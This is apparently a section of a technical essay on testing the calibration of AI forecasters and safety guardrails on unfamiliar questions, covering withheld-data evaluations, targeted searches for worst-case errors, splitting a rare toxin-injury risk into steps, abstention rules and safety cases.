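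An evaluator can create novel questions by keeping some information out of the training data and then asking about it. The simplest way is to ask about events that happened after the training cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) uses only questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after a model's documented training cutoff, so that the model cannot have seen those outcomes.

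Some researchers withhold much longer periods from training. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on historical text and tests it on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 to check for knowledge from after its cutoff. An evaluator could ask such a model for thousands of forecasts whose outcomes are already known. But it is hard to confirm that the training data contains no later information. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a model of classical Chinese, measured how probable the model rated historical accounts of successive years. The model rated accounts of later years as less probable, as expected, but so did models of older text whose training data did not stop at 1840.

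The largest recent test of this kind, *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), turned 4,760 published scientific advances into questions for six models with training cutoffs between October 2023 and August 2025. Some questions asked which of four approaches would lead to an advance, and the two best-calibrated models had ECEs of 0.022 and 0.033 on these. Other questions asked whether a described result would be achieved by a certain date, and all six models had ECEs between 0.16 and 0.31 on those. A model can therefore be well calibrated about which approach will lead to an advance but badly calibrated about whether a result will be achieved by a given date, even when both questions come from the same discovery.

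The models' accuracy on the yes-or-no questions was also close to chance for advances from before their cutoffs, so novelty was not the main cause of the second result. A test on withheld material should therefore include familiar material of the same kind for comparison.

A change of subject can do as much damage as a change of date. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) measured Jev, the commercial model described earlier, on five tasks. *RoboJev* (2026) did the same for a model that judges from video whether a robot has completed its task.

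| Model | Material | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | Requests to a voice assistant | 0.020 |
| Jev | News headlines | 0.076 |
| Jev | Brazilian news, real and fake | 0.087 |
| Jev | Political statements, true and false | 0.162 |
| Jev | Financial tweets | 0.171 |
| RoboJev | The robot it was developed for | 0.032 |
| RoboJev | Unseen domains | 0.148 |

The direction of the error can also change. Jev was overconfident about political statements, while RoboJev often underestimated the probability of success in unseen domains. A fixed safety margin in one direction would not have corrected both errors.

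Calibration sometimes carries over to other sets of questions. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) fitted a correction to a model's confidence on trivia questions and found that it worked almost as well on other question sets, including one about science. But those questions also had short factual answers, so they differed less from the trivia than questions about a new class of hazard would.

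Good results on withheld subjects can support trust, but the evidence builds slowly because each subject counts as only one kind of question. Ten successes out of ten still allow a 26% chance of failure on the next kind. The tests are also expensive. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) spent $336,000 and 7,380 hours of expert time on 405 questions about recent experiments in *SciPredict*, or about 18 hours per question.

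### Searching for the worst errors

Random testing is inefficient at finding rare errors. Fluri and colleagues demonstrated this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Without pawns or castling, rotating the board doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. The researchers compared random positions with positions that a search algorithm had repeatedly altered to make the ratings before and after rotation differ.

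| Difference between ratings | Random positions | Targeted search (three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5–8.9% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2–0.5% |
| More than 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08–0.2% |

The search found several times as many severe errors and fewer slight ones. Its results are weak evidence of how often errors occur in normal play, but a single severe error disproves a claim that there are none.

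Knowing how a model works makes the search for inconsistent answers more effective. Fluri and colleagues also tested a model that predicts whether a court case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact changed the prediction only in borderline cases, but rewording the fact the model paid the most attention to flipped half of its "no violation" predictions.

A search that finds no faults supports trust only if it would probably have found a fault had there been one. Developers can estimate how likely a search is to find a fault by planting some. Suppose searchers who don't know where the planted faults are find 18 of 20. If real faults are equally easy to find, a search that finds none cuts the odds of a fault to a tenth of what they were, so even odds become a probability of about 9%. But real faults may not be equally easy to find, because developers can plant only the kinds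 of fault that somebody has thought of.

Evaluators can apply the same idea to test results they already have by reporting the worst group's score instead of the mean. Jev's average ECE over the five tasks in the earlier table is 0.103, but its worst is 0.171. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) fine-tuned models to judge research and found an ECE of 0.043 in psychology and 0.189 in management, which is the figure a user in management needs.

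The worst result among many groups is partly bad luck. If 20 groups have 100 answers each and a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.4, the gap between forecast and frequency in each group has a standard error of 0.04. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will then appear to understate risk by about 0.075, on average, in the worst of the 20 groups. The evaluator should therefore measure the worst group again on fresh answers, as after any search through groups. The result still doesn't cover groups that nobody listed, a limit it shares with multicalibration.

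### Breaking a rare question into steps

Suppose a user asks for a toxin recipe, and the guardrail has to estimate the probability that answering will injure somebody. Nobody has a record of such cases, but an injury requires three events, and there is separate evidence about each.

| Step | Probability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The user tries the recipe | 0.05 | Surveys of people who asked for similar recipes |
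| The recipe works | 0.2 | Laboratory trials |
| The toxin injures somebody | 0.1 | Records of accidents and crimes with similar substances |

If the steps are independent, the risk is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001.

The steps are much easier to check than the final number. Estimating a probability p to within a factor of two, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 8(1 − p)/p answers, or about 8,000 when p is 0.001. Estimating the product equally well from the three steps takes about 24(1 − p)/p answers per step, where p is that step's probability. The first step needs 456, the second 96 and the third 216, for a total of 768. None of these cases has to be an example of the rare event.

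Errors in the steps multiply. If each of the three probabilities is half as large as it should be, the product is too small by a factor of eight, and the true risk is 0.008. If the errors are unrelated, some will partly cancel. Three estimates that are each good to within a factor of two then give a product good to within a factor of about 3.3, because the squares of independent errors add on a logarithmic scale and 2^√3 ≈ 3.3.

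The list of steps may also be incomplete. For example, the user might sell the recipe instead of trying it. If unlisted routes add another 0.002, the total risk is three times the estimate, however carefully people measured the three steps.

### When the steps depend on one another

The simple product can be wrong even when every step is exactly right. Suppose 1% of the people who ask for the recipe are both skilled and determined to hurt someone.

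| | Share of users | Tries | Would succeed | Would injure somebody | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and determined | 1% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.648 |
| Everyone else | 99% | 0.041 | 0.194 | 0.092 | 0.0007 |
| All users | 100% | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0072 |

The averages for all users match the three estimates, but the risk is 0.0072, seven times the product of those estimates. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 1% of users for whom every step is likely.

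The correct formula multiplies the chance of the first step, the chance of the second among those who took the first, and the chance of the third among those who took both. Here that is 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.48 = 0.0072. Using this formula requires data on people who tried the recipe and on those who succeeded, who are only 1.5% of all users, so splitting the question loses some of its advantage.

A coherence test would not detect the mistake. If three events have probabilities of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.1, the axioms of probability allow any probability from 0 to 0.05 for all three happening together, so 0.001 and 0.0072 are both coherent.

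The upper limit of 0.05 is useful because a chain of events can never be more probable than its least probable step, however the steps depend on each other. A reliable upper bound on the probability of one step therefore applies to the whole route. If a calculation proves that the ingredients cannot yield a harmful dose, the number of people who try the recipe and their intentions no longer matter. A computer can check such a proof, so the only remaining question is whether its assumptions describe the real ingredients. Without a proof, it takes about 3,000 harmless trials to show that a step has a risk below 0.001, by the rule of three.

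The scientist AI's Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. Bengio and colleagues expect that averaging over these statements will make the answers more coherent and improve them on unfamiliar questions. But the Predictor itself judges whether each statement is true, and Potash's results suggest that intermediate statements may add little unless somebody checks them independently. Across the seven models, the answer built from a model's own intermediate probabilities was closer to the truth than its direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases. The Predictor might do better, since none of these models had its training. The user also receives the intermediate statements and may be able to check some of them. For example, a chemist who cannot judge whether a risk of 0.001 is accurate may well be able to judge whether a recipe works.

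### Declining to answer

A forecaster that recognises unfamiliar questions could decline to answer them. A detector can measure how far a question lies from the training examples in the network's numerical representation. It can also check whether repeated answers, or answers from separately trained models, disagree. The evaluator can also ask the model whether it is able to answer.

Asking models whether they could answer a question worked badly in a study by Sehwag and colleagues. They had 15 models predict the results of experiments published after March 2025 and rate how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The models were right about 20% of the time whether they rated a prediction as impossible or as very feasible. Human experts were right equally often overall, but their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they considered infeasible to about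 80% on those they considered feasible. The models also did better on the questions that the experts considered feasible, so the experts' feasibility ratings were a better guide to these models' accuracy than the models' own ratings.

Other models rank their answers better by confidence. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, the fine-tuned models in every field were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. For most combinations of model and field, the models could reach 80% accuracy by answering only the questions they were most confident about, but these were at most 35% of the questions.

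It is also difficult to choose the confidence level below which a system should decline to answer. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* tested rules that use labelled examples to set this level, with the aim of keeping the error rate below a promised limit. A rule that used the observed error rate without allowing for chance kept the error rate below the limit in only 20 of 40 cases. Learn then Test, a stricter rule that allows for chance, did so in 39. Both rules needed labelled examples from the same subject, which aren't available for a new hazard. The promised limit also applies to the average over accepted answers, like the guarantees of conformal prediction.

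When successes are rare, there can be very little evidence on how well confidence ranks them. The model that Khaitan and colleagues tested on open conjectures tended to give higher probabilities to the ones it solved. In one half of the list, it solved only one of 46 conjectures, and it had given that one a higher probability than only about 17% of the others, counting ties as half. This suggests the opposite pattern, but one success is almost no evidence either way.

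Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when novelty is rare. Suppose 100 of a million questions concern a new hazard, and the detector flags 95% of these and 5% of all the others. It catches 95 hazardous questions and misses 5, but it also flags about 50,000 ordinary ones. Experts reviewing the flagged questions would find about one hazardous question in every 530. With a higher threshold for flagging, they would have fewer questions to review, but the detector would miss more hazardous ones.

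The effect of declining a question depends on what the user does next. If the user turns to a system with no guardrail, declining prevents no harm. A calibration record does not include the effects of declining, so a system that answers homework questions and declines everything about rare poisons may have an excellent record. An evaluator should therefore report the share of important questions that the system answers, along with its accuracy on them. A system that answers 20 out of 100 important questions and gets 19 right is 95% accurate on those it answers, but it fails to help with the other 80.

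### Combining the evidence in a safety case

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument breaks the main claim into smaller ones and lists the evidence and assumptions behind each. Part of a safety case for the toxin recipe might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
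|---|---|---|
| The guardrail recognises requests of this kind | Tests with withheld toxins, targeted search | New toxins resemble the withheld ones |
| It does not understate their risk | Separate checks of the three steps | The list covers every important route to harm |
| It declines when it is unsure | Planted unfamiliar questions | Real unfamiliar questions are as easy to detect |
| Declining is safe | Review of what users do next | Users do not find the recipe elsewhere |

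Listing the assumptions shows a reviewer what to challenge. The 2026 paper on the scientist AI already does some of this by stating its assumptions and naming the harms it leaves out, but whoever builds the system still has work to do. For example, the design depends on labeling each source as either a direct observation or somebody's claim. Bengio and colleagues specify what this step must achieve but not an algorithm for it, so a safety case would need evidence that the finished algorithm labels sources correctly.

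Doubt about the assumptions can easily outweigh the risk that the argument calculates. Suppose the argument shows that the risk is at most r if its assumptions hold. If d is the probability that they don't, and h is the risk in that case, then

total risk ≤ (1 − d) × r + d × h.

With r = 0.001, d = 0.05 and h = 0.1, the total is about 0.006, and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Lowering r with more tests would hardly help. The total falls below 0.002 only if the doubt d is about 1% or less. An argument with five assumptions, each with a 1% chance of being false, can have a total doubt of 5%.

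A second argument for the same claim helps if it can hold when the first fails. If two arguments each had a 5% chance of failing and were independent, both would fail only 0.25% of the time, and the total risk in the example would fall to about 0.00125. But if the tests on withheld toxins and the targeted search both use the same experts' list of hazards, a hazard missing from the list makes both arguments fail. The chance that both fail could then be as high as 5%, the same as for the first argument alone.
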